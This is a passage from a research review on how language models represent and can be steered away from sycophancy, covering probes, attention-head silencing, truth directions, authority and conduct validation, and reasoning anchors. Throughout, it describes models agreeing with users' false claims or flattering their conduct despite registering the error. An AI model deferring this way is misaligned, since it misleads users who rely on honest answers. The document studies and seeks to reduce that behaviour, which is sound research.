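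Another test dropped the personas and used situations that invite each kind of agreement. Probes still identified the kind with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18, but they may have detected the situation rather than how the model responded to it. Probes trained on prompts with personas transferred poorly to prompts without them until the researchers corrected for a constant shift, which raised accuracy to 81.7%. All three personas shared one dominant sycophancy direction, so a persona may influence how much the model defers while a common component produces the deference.

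### How much this counts against a separate direction

Buchan tested one way of building a vector, using an agree set that mixed sycophantic and genuine agreement. For the agreement grid, Vennemeyer and colleagues instead put genuine agreement among the examples without the target behaviour. In the worked example, sycophantic agreement minus an equal mix of genuine agreement and disagreement gives (2, 4), which has half as much agreement and twice as much deference as Buchan's (4, 2). The vector still contains some agreement, but its name describes it much more accurately.

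The choice of layer may also have mattered. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that early layers mainly distinguish agreement from disagreement, and layer 8 is only a quarter of the way through Llama. But Buchan found the same lack of specificity at layer 16, so the contrast set is the more likely cause.

Steering affected sycophantic items about six times as much as true statements, which also supports a separate direction. If the vector encoded only yes and no, it would be hard to explain why facts with small margins held up so well. But the sycophantic items were nearly all matters of taste, and the model almost never endorsed false facts even before steering, so the difference may be between opinions and facts, with no special role for deference. A clearer test would steer a model that endorses claims it knows to be false, and compare the effects on false and true claims of the same kind.

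Buchan proposes two explanations for the unequal effects, which imply different results from steering attention heads. A few heads may clearly distinguish sycophantic agreement from agreement with true statements, and the residual stream may blur this distinction by adding their outputs to everything else. Steering those heads should then reduce only sycophantic agreement. Alternatively, the unequal effects may arise only as the model writes its reply, because a small early disturbance grows in one case and dies out in the other. Steering heads at a single layer should then be no more specific than steering the residual stream.

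Nobody has yet used the dual-stance test on head-level steering. Neither Genadi and colleagues nor Sixing Chen and colleagues had users assert a true answer. If the opinion heads carry the user's view separately from the model's knowledge, silencing them should stop Llama from agreeing both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, but it should still agree that the Earth is round.

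## The case that deference depends on the machinery that detects falsehood

When a model agrees with a user's false claim, it may have failed to detect the error, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (April 2026), Manav Pandey calls these accounts "blind agreement" and "registered-but-overridden", and argues for the second.

On this account, the attention heads that respond to a user's false claim are largely the same ones that respond to any false statement, and later components produce agreement despite them. This would make recovering the model's own judgement of the claim more promising, because that judgement would already exist inside the model. But deference would be less separable from factual judgement than the evidence from opinion heads suggests, since it would depend partly on heads that respond to truth and falsehood.

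### Comparing heads across tasks

Pandey put trivia questions into two kinds of prompt. In the sycophancy task, the user names an answer and asks "Am I correct?" Pandey calls the other task "factual lying", although the model only has to judge whether a statement is true or false. Half the prompts in each task contain a correct answer and half a wrong one, and the tasks use different questions.

Each head then gets a score for each task:

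$$s = \|W_O(\bar v^{\,\text{wrong}} - \bar v^{\,\text{right}})\|$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average of what the head gathers from the prompt, and $W_O$ is the matrix that turns that average into the head's contribution to the residual stream. A head scores highly if its contribution just before the model answers changes a lot when the answer in the prompt is wrong instead of right.

For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey compared the top $\sqrt{N}$ in each task. Two unrelated rankings would then share about one head.

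| Model | Heads in the model | Top heads compared | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 |

Across twelve open models, the sycophancy and true-or-false tasks shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. The overlap seems to come from judging correctness. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with another that required this judgement, 13 of the 15 heads still matched, but only 5 matched when the replacement did not require it. In seven models, the sycophancy task also shared between 25% and 74% of its top heads with a task in which the model was told to lie.

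The score measures how much a head's output changes, not how much the answer depends on it, so Pandey also ranked heads in three small models by patching them one at a time. The top 15 heads for the two tasks had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. Three shared heads is still more than the roughly 0.2 expected by chance, but it is a much weaker overlap than the 21 of 32 in the table.

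Pandey also compared the connections between heads using path patching, which copies an activation along a single connection and leaves the rest of the run alone. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on the two tasks correlated at 0.993. With instructed lying included, the correlations ranged from 0.973 to 0.996 over 216 connections, and from 0.988 to 0.995 in Phi-4. A few strong connections can dominate such a correlation when most of the others have very little effect. In Phi-4, the connections from shared heads restored 90–102% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, while those from other heads restored almost none. So the correlations mainly show that the same strong connections matter in each task.

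### Silencing the shared heads

In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey set the output of all 13 shared heads to zero. The model then agreed with 81% of the users' wrong claims, up from 28%. Its accuracy on the true-or-false task barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

These heads evidently reduce deference, since silencing them increases it, whereas silencing the opinion heads that Sixing Chen and colleagues found reduces it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports heads that increase deference in Gemma-2-2B itself. Gupta and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and reset seven heads to their output without the hint. This reversed 80% of the cases in which the hint had changed a correct answer. The same small model therefore seems to contain both kinds of heads. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Pandey's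 users ask for a yes or no, and Gupta and colleagues found that the heads they identified matter much less outside multiple choice.

The distinction matters because silencing heads can raise or lower agreement, depending on which signal they carry. Suppose the model agrees whenever $o - f$ is above zero, where $o$ is the pull of the user's opinion and $f$ is the signal that the claim is false. With $o = 2$ and $f = 3$, the difference is −1 and the model disagrees. Silencing the heads that carry $f$ raises the difference to 2, so the model agrees, while silencing the heads that carry $o$ lowers it to −3, so the model disagrees more firmly. Strengthening $f$ would also reduce agreement with false claims, but it wouldn't remove the pull of the user's opinion.

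Silencing doesn't add deference in every model. This table gives the change in the score for agreeing over disagreeing when Pandey silenced the shared heads, and when the silenced heads were random ones with output weights of the same size:

| Model | Shared heads | Matched random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
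| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3 8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |

Silencing the shared heads in Mistral had little more effect than silencing random ones. In Qwen3 8B, silencing the shared heads reduced the model's rate of agreement with wrong claims from 100% to 39%.

Another test makes the Gemma result harder to interpret. Pandey silenced every attention head in the model, then restored the shared heads one by one. Restoring two of the 208 heads was enough to return agreement with wrong claims to its normal level of 32% in this test, and the rate peaked at 58%. Pandey concludes that the shared heads are sufficient to produce sycophancy. But agreement rises both when an intact model loses these heads and when a model without any heads gets them back, so they can't simply suppress agreement. A model with almost no working attention is also so far from its normal state that its agreement may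 have little to do with deference.

### Necessity at 70 billion parameters

The evidence that the heads are necessary is weaker in the largest models. Pandey replaced the output of the shared heads with its average, a gentler intervention than setting it to zero. In Llama 3.1 70B, agreement with wrong claims rose by only 3.5 percentage points, an effect no clearer than that of silencing random heads. In Llama 3.3 70B, it rose by 3 points.

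Pandey's explanation is redundancy, which is plausible because backup heads often take over in other experiments. Llama 3.3 70B also agreed with only 3.5% of wrong claims initially, so its score could shift a lot without changing many answers. But redundancy makes the account harder to test, because finding no effect no longer counts against it.

Other tests at this size did find effects. Pandey copied the shared heads' activations from clean runs into corrupted ones, which closed about 13% of the gap between the runs in both Llama models. Copying random heads closed none or almost none of it. The shared heads therefore contribute, but 13% is a modest share for heads that Pandey calls sufficient. Projecting the sycophancy direction out of the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 27 points in Llama 3.3 70B. Projection removes the direction regardless of which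 components wrote it, so this result is better evidence for the role of the signal than for the role of these particular heads.

### How the heads relate to factual judgement

Gemma's steady accuracy on the true-or-false task is good evidence that silencing the heads didn't simply damage the model, but it also counts against the idea that the heads detect falsehood. If Gemma needed them to tell true statements from false ones, silencing them should have made it less accurate.

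Gemma's attention patterns suggest an explanation. The top shared heads attend to the same tokens, mostly punctuation and template words, whether the user is right or wrong. Pandey infers that those tokens already carry information about correctness. The heads would then pass on information computed by earlier layers, and other components could pass it on just as well when the prompt asks for "true" or "false". On this reading, resistance to the user depends on one route from that information to the answer, and the model can lose that route without losing its ability to tell true from false.

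Accuracy is a fairly coarse check, since a model can become much less sure of its answers before any of them change. Pandey reports that silencing left accuracy unchanged at 50% in Qwen3 8B. Guessing would give the same score if half the statements were true, so this result doesn't show that the model kept an ability. The drop from 68.5% to 67.5% in Qwen2.5 32B is better evidence.

### Truth of the claim, or deference to it?

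Sixing Chen and colleagues object that Pandey found the heads by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion. This objection seems right. The user states an opinion in every sycophancy prompt, so the effect of having an opinion to defer to largely cancels out, leaving mostly the difference in whether the claim is true. Pandey's own control also supports the objection, since the overlap fell to 5 of 15 without a correctness judgement.

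The objection also explains why agreement with wrong claims rose from 10.5% to 100% when Pandey projected the "sycophancy direction" out of Gemma-2-27B. Removing a direction for deference should have lowered agreement, so the direction makes more sense as a signal that the user is wrong.

This is compatible with much of the account, because Pandey claims that the heads respond to falsehood. But it makes the overlap less surprising, since both tasks vary whether an answer fits a question. We would expect many of the same heads to respond in both unless the model judged users' claims completely differently from other statements.

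The heads might also encode the model's coming reply rather than its judgement of the claim. Pandey took the readings before the model had written anything, which avoids one problem with the agreement grid, but the activations may already encode a "no" by the end of the prompt. In Gemma, the shared direction promotes words such as "neither" and "nothing" at one end and "yup" and "agreed" at the other. Sixing Chen and colleagues note that studies of sycophancy have rarely separated heads that carry an opinion from heads that output an answer. Changing the user's question to "Am I wrong?" would help separate them. A head that detects falsehood should still respond to false claims, while a head that prepares "no" should respond to true ones, because "no" would now be the correct reply to them.

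To show that a model detects an error and agrees anyway, a study has to find the error signal in the cases where the model agrees. Gemma rejected 72% of the wrong claims, so comparing all the wrong claims with all the right ones mostly reflects the wrong claims it rejected. The signal could be strong in those cases and missing in the 28% where Gemma agreed.

The best evidence on this comes from Qwen3 8B, which agreed with every wrong claim on the held-out questions. Pandey trained a linear probe to tell wrong claims from right ones in the sycophancy task, and it also separated isolated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. Qwen's activations therefore contained information about falsehood that its answers to users didn't reflect. But if its 50% score on the true-or-false task was chance, its answers didn't reflect that information when nobody had stated an opinion either.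 Qwen may have had a general problem using the information in its answers, unrelated to the user's opinion.

Pandey also used the logit lens to compare cases where a model gave in with cases where it didn't. The difference between the two groups peaked before the final layer and then shrank in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral 7B, but was largest at the final layer in Llama 3.1 70B. Pandey takes the earlier peak as a sign that the model reaches the correct answer and later overrides it. A difference between two averages can't establish this, because it doesn't show whether the model ever favoured the correct answer in the cases where it gave in. In Wang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model never clearly favoured the correct answer in such cases.

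### Shared heads and separate directions

Two behaviours can use the same heads but different directions. The output of a single head in Llama 3.1 8B can vary along 128 independent directions, and Pandey's score measures the size of the change in that output but not its direction. Suppose a head's output differs by (5, 12) between false and true statements, and by (12, −5) between agreeing and disagreeing about pizza. Both differences have length 13, so the head gets the same score on both tasks. But their dot product is 60 − 60 = 0, so the directions are at right angles.

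Pandey also tested opinions that have no correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, the top attention heads for these opinions overlapped with those for both factual tasks, sycophancy and true-or-false, far more than chance would predict. But the direction for agreeing or disagreeing with an opinion was nearly at right angles to the one for factual correctness, with absolute cosines below 0.14. The top heads for the two factual tasks wrote in more similar directions, with average cosines between 0.43 and 0.81 depending on the model.

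Jain and colleagues report a similar result. Probes could distinguish their three sycophantic personas, but all three used largely the same attention heads. Only the warm persona also used some specialised heads of its own.

This distinction affects how to remove deference. Silencing a head removes everything it writes, but projecting out one direction can spare the rest, so deference and factual judgement could be separable even if one head served both. The opinion result may support separability, because agreement with an opinion was nearly at right angles to factual correctness and is arguably closer to deference than Pandey's sycophancy direction is.

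Shared heads alone may also be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Silencing the heads common to all three tasks had small and inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions. It lowered the agreement rate by 6.5 points in Llama 3.3 70B, shifted Gemma-2-2B's scores slightly towards agreement, and had no clear effect in Llama 3.1 70B. Pandey therefore claims only that agreement with opinions involves the same head positions, not the whole mechanism.

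### The conflict with Genadi's result

Genadi and colleagues reported only limited overlap between sycophancy and truthfulness, with an average cosine of −0.22 between the two directions. Pandey attributes the limited overlap to differences in prompt format, and says the new study avoids them by using identical templates for both tasks.

The templates were identical only within each task. A prompt in which a user asks "Am I correct?" has a different format from one that asks for a true-or-false judgement, and Pandey describes the templates as structurally distinct elsewhere in the paper. Format could still explain part of the disagreement, since the formats in Genadi's study differed.

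A simpler explanation is that the studies use "sycophancy" for different contrasts. Genadi's probes separate dialogues in which the model gives up a correct answer from those in which it keeps it, while Pandey's score separates users who are wrong from users who are right. A head can respond strongly to whether the user is right and still carry little information about whether the model will give in. The findings may therefore not conflict. The heads that respond to a user's false claim could overlap heavily with those that respond to other falsehoods, while the heads that predict whether the model will give in overlap with them less.

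### Whether truth directions carry over to sycophantic answers

If a model internally represents its sycophantic answer as false, a probe for falsehood should detect it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, covering definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on one kind usually worked well on the others.

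The sycophancy test began with science questions to establish which answers the model preferred. It then repeated each question with an introduction from a user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and named an answer. In the "lying" examples, the user named a different option and the model switched to it. In the honest examples, the user named the option the model had already preferred. The model agrees with the user in both sets, so a general tendency to agree can't explain a difference between them.

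The truth probes almost completely failed on these examples, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained directly on the sycophancy examples scored above 0.95, so the activations distinguished the two sets, but mostly not along the directions that separate other truths from falsehoods. This counts against the toy explanation of the agreement grid, because the truth probes should have worked if sycophantic agreement were just agreement plus ordinary falsehood.

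Ying and colleagues propose that models contain a spectrum of truth directions, some specific to one domain and others that work across many. They support this with a single probe trained on all the domains together, which also worked on sycophancy. So a general direction may exist even if probes transfer poorly from one domain to another.

A successful joint probe doesn't prove that the domains share anything either. Suppose ordinary truth varies only along the first of two axes and sycophantic truth only along the second. The direction (1, 1) would then separate true from false in both domains, even though they share no truth direction. The researchers acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones.

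They also found that ordinary cosines are a poor guide to whether two probes detect the same thing. Most pairs had cosines near zero, including the probes for definitions and for facts about the world, even though transfer from definitions to facts was almost perfect, at 0.99. A better measure takes account of how the activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

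where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same activations. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Pandey's near-zero cosines for opinions and Genadi's −0.22 are both ordinary cosines, so neither is strong evidence that the directions work independently.

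Pandey's probes transferred much better, from the sycophancy task to isolated statements, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, though only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey suggests that probes trained on the whole residual stream pick up features specific to one task, while a difference of means keeps only what the tasks share. But an appendix describes the successful probe as a logistic regression on the residual stream, which is the kind that failed for Ying and colleagues. The choice of examples probably matters more, since Pandey's probe was trained to detect that a user was wrong from activations recorded before the model replied, whereas Ying's test cases were the model's own answers after it had given in. Resistance to the user doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Qwen3 8B agreed with every wrong claim and its probe still transferred well.

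A model may therefore represent falsehood clearly when it reads the user's claim, but much less clearly in its own answer after it has deferred. Llama 3.3 70B deferred on only 8.5% of the science questions, and less often when it was confident or correct. When an apparent expert disagreed, it may no longer have represented its first answer as the true one. A truth probe would then have no falsehood to detect, and the probe trained on sycophancy might detect only that the expert's answer differed from the one the model would otherwise have chosen.

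The format of the answers could also have contributed to the failure, since the truth probes were trained on full statements, while the sycophantic answers named a lettered option. But format can't easily explain the whole failure, because probes trained on four of the kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the same model and only 0.62 in the chat model.

Ying and colleagues also ran a test close to the control that the agreement grid lacked. They steered Llama 3.1 8B along directions specific to each domain while it answered factual questions on which nobody had stated an opinion. Most directions slightly increased its preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, by 0.05 on average in log-probability. The sycophancy-specific direction, which remained after the researchers removed the general truth directions, reduced that preference by more than the 0.07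 reduction from the general truth direction. These effects are small, but a pure deference direction should have had no effect on such questions.

### Treating the user's claim as evidence

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer another account, arguing that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. The truth-probe result fits this account, in which the model neither overlooks the error nor suppresses what it knows.

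One experiment tested four frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on questions they could answer correctly, adding a claim that supported a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. When the user and a source each supported a different wrong answer, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. However, an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

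If a model knew that the user was wrong and agreed to please them, it should answer correctly when the user can't see the reply. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told the models that only an independent grader would see their answers and would score them on factual correctness. The user's false claim still changed the answers by about as much as before. They also checked that the models understood who would see the answers and used this information when it mattered. This is evidence against pretence, though training could also have produced a habit of agreeing regardless of the audience.

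An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B suggests that deference and ordinary updating share components. The researchers set 1,000 weights in each model to zero, choosing them only for their contribution to sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed almost the same, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, even when their own answer was wrong. When the researchers instead chose weights for their role in updating from reliable sources, about a third were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy yielded 70–85% of the same weights, so the sets for sycophancy and updating are related but far from identical.

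On this account, the signal from Pandey's heads could be the model's own evidence against the claim, which it weighs against the user's word. Silencing the heads would remove that evidence and make the model more likely to agree with the user, as happened in Gemma. If so, the model could detect that a claim conflicts with what it has learned and still end up representing the claim as true.

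## Whether one component covers all forms of deference

If deference is a layer on top of a model's own judgement, removing it should work however the user applies the pressure. The opinion heads already cast some doubt on this, since they matter when the user points to an answer but mostly not when the user only asks "Are you sure?". Researchers have looked inside models for at least five forms of deference:

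| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| False factual claim | The user says that the Nile flows into Lake Victoria. |
| Opinion with no correct answer | The user says that mathematics is too abstract to be worth learning. |
| Bare doubt | The user rejects an answer without offering another. |
| Claimed authority | The prompt attributes a wrong answer to a physician or a verified source. |
| Validation of conduct | The user describes a quarrel and hopes to hear that they behaved well. |

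Praise has its own direction, but it needn't change the model's answer, so it isn't deference in the sense used here. If each of the five forms of deference had its own component, researchers could still remove all five, but they couldn't be sure that this would also remove an untested sixth form.

### False facts and opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared the first two forms using double dissociation, an idea from neuropsychology. If one brain injury impairs speech but spares comprehension, and another does the reverse, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain. The first injury alone wouldn't show this, because speech might just be easier to disrupt. In a model, the equivalent is one vector that changes deference on facts but not on opinions, and another that does the opposite.

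They built conversations of two turns:

1. GPT-5-mini writes a user's message and an assistant's reply. For facts, the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. For opinions, the user states a strong view and the assistant takes a more neutral position.
2. The user objects with one of ten phrases, such as "No, that's not right."
3. The model under study writes the next reply, and GPT-5 labels it as giving in, standing firm or neither.

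From 3,000 conversations of each kind, the researchers kept 500 in which the model gave in and 500 in which it stood firm, with the same average length in both sets. They read the activations at the end of the reply. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5's labels on 88% of a sample. But GPT-5-mini wrote the first reply, so the conversations don't show whether the models being tested knew the facts, and they may sometimes have given in because they didn't.

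The table shows how well each probe worked on both kinds of conversation and how much each steering vector could change the rate at which the model gave in.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts: AUROC on facts, on opinions | 0.98, 0.91 | 0.91, 0.61 |
| Probe trained on opinions: AUROC on opinions, on facts | 0.93, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |
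| Deference on facts: range with fact vector, with opinion vector | 68, 64 points | 22, 11 points |
| Deference on opinions: range with opinion vector, with fact vector | 80, 82 points | 59, 19 points |

In Gemma, the two forms nearly coincide, and either vector can replace the other. In Llama, probes trained on one form lose 0.22 to 0.30 AUROC when tested on the other, and the two vectors are nearly orthogonal.

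The steering results for Llama fall short of a double dissociation, though. The opinion vector shifted deference on opinions much more than deference on facts (59 points against 11), but the fact vector shifted both by about the same amount (22 and 19). Deference on facts was hard to shift with either vector, so the opinion vector's small effect there may be due more to that resistance than to the vector being specific to opinions. A double dissociation is meant to rule out this explanation.

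Baez and colleagues also tried to reduce Llama's deference with one vector built from both kinds of example, and then with the two vectors, each at its own strength. They allowed only settings at which all but a few replies fitted one of the two labels. The single vector reduced deference to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions, and the pair reduced it to 9% and 7%. Some of the pair's advantage is automatic because the single vector is roughly the average of the other two, so a search over both strengths includes nearly everything the single vector can do. The paper gives the lowest rate for each form separately, so the 9% and 7% may need different settings.

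Gemma may appear to have a single component for deference on facts and opinions simply because it uses similar stock phrases for both. A classifier that saw only the words of Gemma's replies scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as well as the probes. When Gemma gives in, it writes "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" about the Nile and "You're right to push back" about museums. When it stands firm, it opens with "Okay, I understand you disagree" in both kinds of conversation. A vector for these openings would work on both facts and opinions, since a model that has just written "You're right" will usually go on to agree. In Llama, the classifier did worse than the probes (0.88 on facts and 0.84 on opinions), so wording explains less there. Building the vectors from activations just before the reply would better test whether Gemma has one kind of deference, because it would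 not yet have written any of these phrases.

### Claimed authority

In the medical questions that Joswin and colleagues used, the same wrong hint lowered accuracy more as the speaker's rank rose from first-year student to third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. Rank affected how strongly the hinted answer rose, but not the layer at which the change began. When the difference between the physician's and the first-year student's activations was computed for a single question, adding it to a run with a lower-ranked speaker reduced accuracy towards the level seen with the physician. The difference averaged over questions did not have this effect.

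Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, did get averaged vectors to work. They compared a note that a "verified source" gives a certain wrong answer with a user who claims to be a domain expert and gives the same answer. The note overturned 45–88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. For each cue, they took the average difference between prompts with and without it, then projected that direction out. These are the changes in how often the models followed the wrong answer, in percentage points:

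| Model and direction removed | Following the source | Following the user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, source direction | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, user direction | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, source direction | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, user direction | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, source direction | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, user direction | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The results for Qwen and GPT-OSS are close to a double dissociation between deference to the user and deference to a source. In OLMo, the dissociation is only one-way, because removing the source direction reduced deference to the user slightly more than removing the user direction did.

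The source and user directions were almost the same vector, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.99, but removing one could still leave deference to the other intact. Suppose, for example, that the source's note shifts the activation by (1, 0.2) and the user's claim shifts it by (1, −0.2). The first number represents that somebody has endorsed an answer, and the second represents who it was. The cosine is 0.92. Projecting the source's direction out of the user's shift leaves about (0.08, −0.38), so the shared part almost vanishes but the part specific to the user nearly doubles in size. If later layers respond mainly to the second number, deference to the user will persist or even increase, as it did in GPT-OSS. Kumar and Chopra suggest a shared component of this kind but don't claim to have isolated it.

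They tested the second number more directly by moving activations along the part of the source–user difference that the two cues don't share, without changing the prompt. Making the source look more like a user closed 55–61% of the gap between the two cues. But a separate authority vector, built from trivia with and without a source's endorsement, also affected how some models responded to a persistent user. Adding it raised the share of conversations in which the model eventually gave in from 39% to 91% for GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% for Qwen3.5. The other three models showed no clear change. One of them, Gemma 4, followed wrong sources more than half the time, but no setting of the vector reliably changed whether it followed a source.

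The conflict with Joswin's result may be due to the choice of layer, since Kumar and Chopra searched many layers and strengths and reported the best, while Joswin and colleagues tried only one layer, fairly late in the model. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) also reports that steering reduced deference to authority in all 30 configurations tested. The rate of deference fell to about 25% in three models but never below 32.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, which the paper links to a more diffuse representation of authority.

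### Validation of the user's conduct

Myra Cheng and colleagues built the ELEPHANT benchmark to measure social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image. The benchmark includes requests for advice and posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Its measures include whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids giving clear guidance, or accepts a questionable framing of the problem.

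At least two steering studies rely on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. *No Matter Who You Are* (Seungjong Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) looked for features of addressing somebody, without using any examples of sycophancy. The researchers compared the same text under instructions to reply to a person and under instructions to continue the text. They picked the two features that differed most, one stronger under each instruction, and steered with each.

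| | Towards continuing text | No steering | Towards replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, answers reversed after doubt | 73.5% | 75.5% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, validation score on conduct posts | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answers reversed after doubt | 67.0% | 72.1% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, validation score on conduct posts | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The same features also changed how soon the models gave up their position in debates with no correct answer. This is the best evidence so far that several forms of deference have something in common, including in Llama, where Baez and colleagues found deference on facts and deference on opinions to be far apart. Across three kinds of addressing feature, 112 of 120 comparisons in the two chat models showed a significant change in the expected direction, compared with 4 of 64 in their base versions.

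But the effects were uneven. Steering towards continuing text halved Llama's validation score but reduced its reversals after doubt by only 5 points. Seungjong Sun and colleagues also took a feature of replying from each base model and added it to the chat version. Gemma then endorsed users' wrong factual answers 36 points more often, but sided with users about their conduct only 8 points more often. In Llama, the increases were 0.4 points on facts and 37 on conduct. Llama's scores on facts also shifted towards agreement, but few answers changed. So even a shared feature can mainly affect facts in one model and conduct in another.

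This feature seems to register that the model is talking to somebody, and training may have tied agreeable behaviour to that, so it is also doubtful that the feature represents deference. In the conduct test, human readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, so the test can't show whether a steered model would still side with a user who had behaved well.

In the other study, *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) built features from graded examples of sycophancy. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each reply three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so, then kept only features whose average activity never fell from one level of sycophancy to the next. A feature that follows the degree of sycophancy should be less likely to be a side effect of the wording than one that only differs between two extremes.

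On a scale from −10 to +10, a judge gave the replies meant to be neutral an average sycophancy score of 6.0 and the three more sycophantic versions 9.7, 9.9 and 9.5. Those three versions hardly differed in sycophancy, so a feature could pass the test by tracking something else that increased with each rewrite.

Bohacek and colleagues set the selected features to zero and got an ELEPHANT score of 0.33 in the best of ten versions, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is less sycophantic. The worst version scored 0.48. Features from ordinary pairs of examples gave 0.45 or 0.47, and a system prompt also gave 0.33. They scored replies to 50 opinion questions instead of ELEPHANT's own material, and left out its measure of moral endorsement because no question involved a conflict. The result therefore reflects how validating the replies sound more than whether they approve of the user's conduct. Because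 many features were changed at once, even a larger effect wouldn't be evidence of a single direction.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and deference can enter at any sentence. In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic and independent reasoning were hard to tell apart from activations over the whole response, but easier to tell apart over short passages. They therefore had another model pick out revealing sentences from early, middle and late in the reasoning, and used these to build probes and a steering vector.

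As the model reasons, the probes score each new stretch of text. When the highest score passes a threshold, the method resets the steering strength to

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\min} + (\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min})\,\bar s,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score across the monitored layers. The model gets more steering when its reasoning looks more sycophantic.

Hu and colleagues tested four kinds of misleading cue: a suggestion from the user, unauthorised access to an answer, a validation function and leaked metadata. In a reasoning version of Llama 8B, the method raised MMLU accuracy by 5.5 points with the user's suggestion and 6.0 with unauthorised access, but by only 1.6 with the validation function and 0.7 with leaked metadata.

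The method ranked first or second on 33 of 48 measures, but it did better on accuracy than on deference. When the user suggested an answer, it gave the most correct answers of the five methods on all three sets of questions, averaged over three models. It never had the lowest rate of adopting the user's answer, and on competition mathematics it had the highest rate, at 13.7%, against 4.6% for a method that took a majority vote over several attempts. A model can get more answers right and still adopt the user's answer more often if it makes fewer errors of other kinds. The steering may therefore have improved reasoning in general.

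Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences that commit a model to the user's answer. They used science questions that each model usually got right when asked neutrally, and put each one at the end of a conversation in which the user shares a worry or a personal story. For every sentence $s_k$ in the reasoning, they had the model finish from that point 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it, and computed

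$$\text{importance}(s_k) = \text{accuracy without } s_k - \text{accuracy with } s_k.$$

A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if its importance was at least 0.5. In one example, a user whose grandmother lost her village to a tsunami suggests that tidal waves form at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The model favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, for four sentences. In the fifth, it mentions the village and starts to favour tidal waves.

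In the Llama-based model, 87% of the sycophantic chains of reasoning contained a sentence with this much influence, compared with 13% of the correct ones. In the sycophantic chains, the model favours the right answer before switching, unlike in Wang and colleagues' experiments on direct answers. A component that acts once, just before the answer, would describe this process poorly.

Whether the commitment has a distinctive internal trace again depends on the model. In the Llama-based model, probes on activations identified anchors 15 points more accurately than a classifier that counted words. In Falcon-H1R, which combines attention with another way of carrying information forward, the word-count classifier was 9 points more accurate. Duszenko and colleagues suggest that Falcon stores the signal somewhere their probes can't read. The evidence for this is shaky because the paper gives the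 probe's accuracy at the same Falcon layer as 79% in one place and no better than chance in another. They didn't steer any of the models, so the probes show where commitment can be read but not what would prevent it.

### One direction, or one for each model and form

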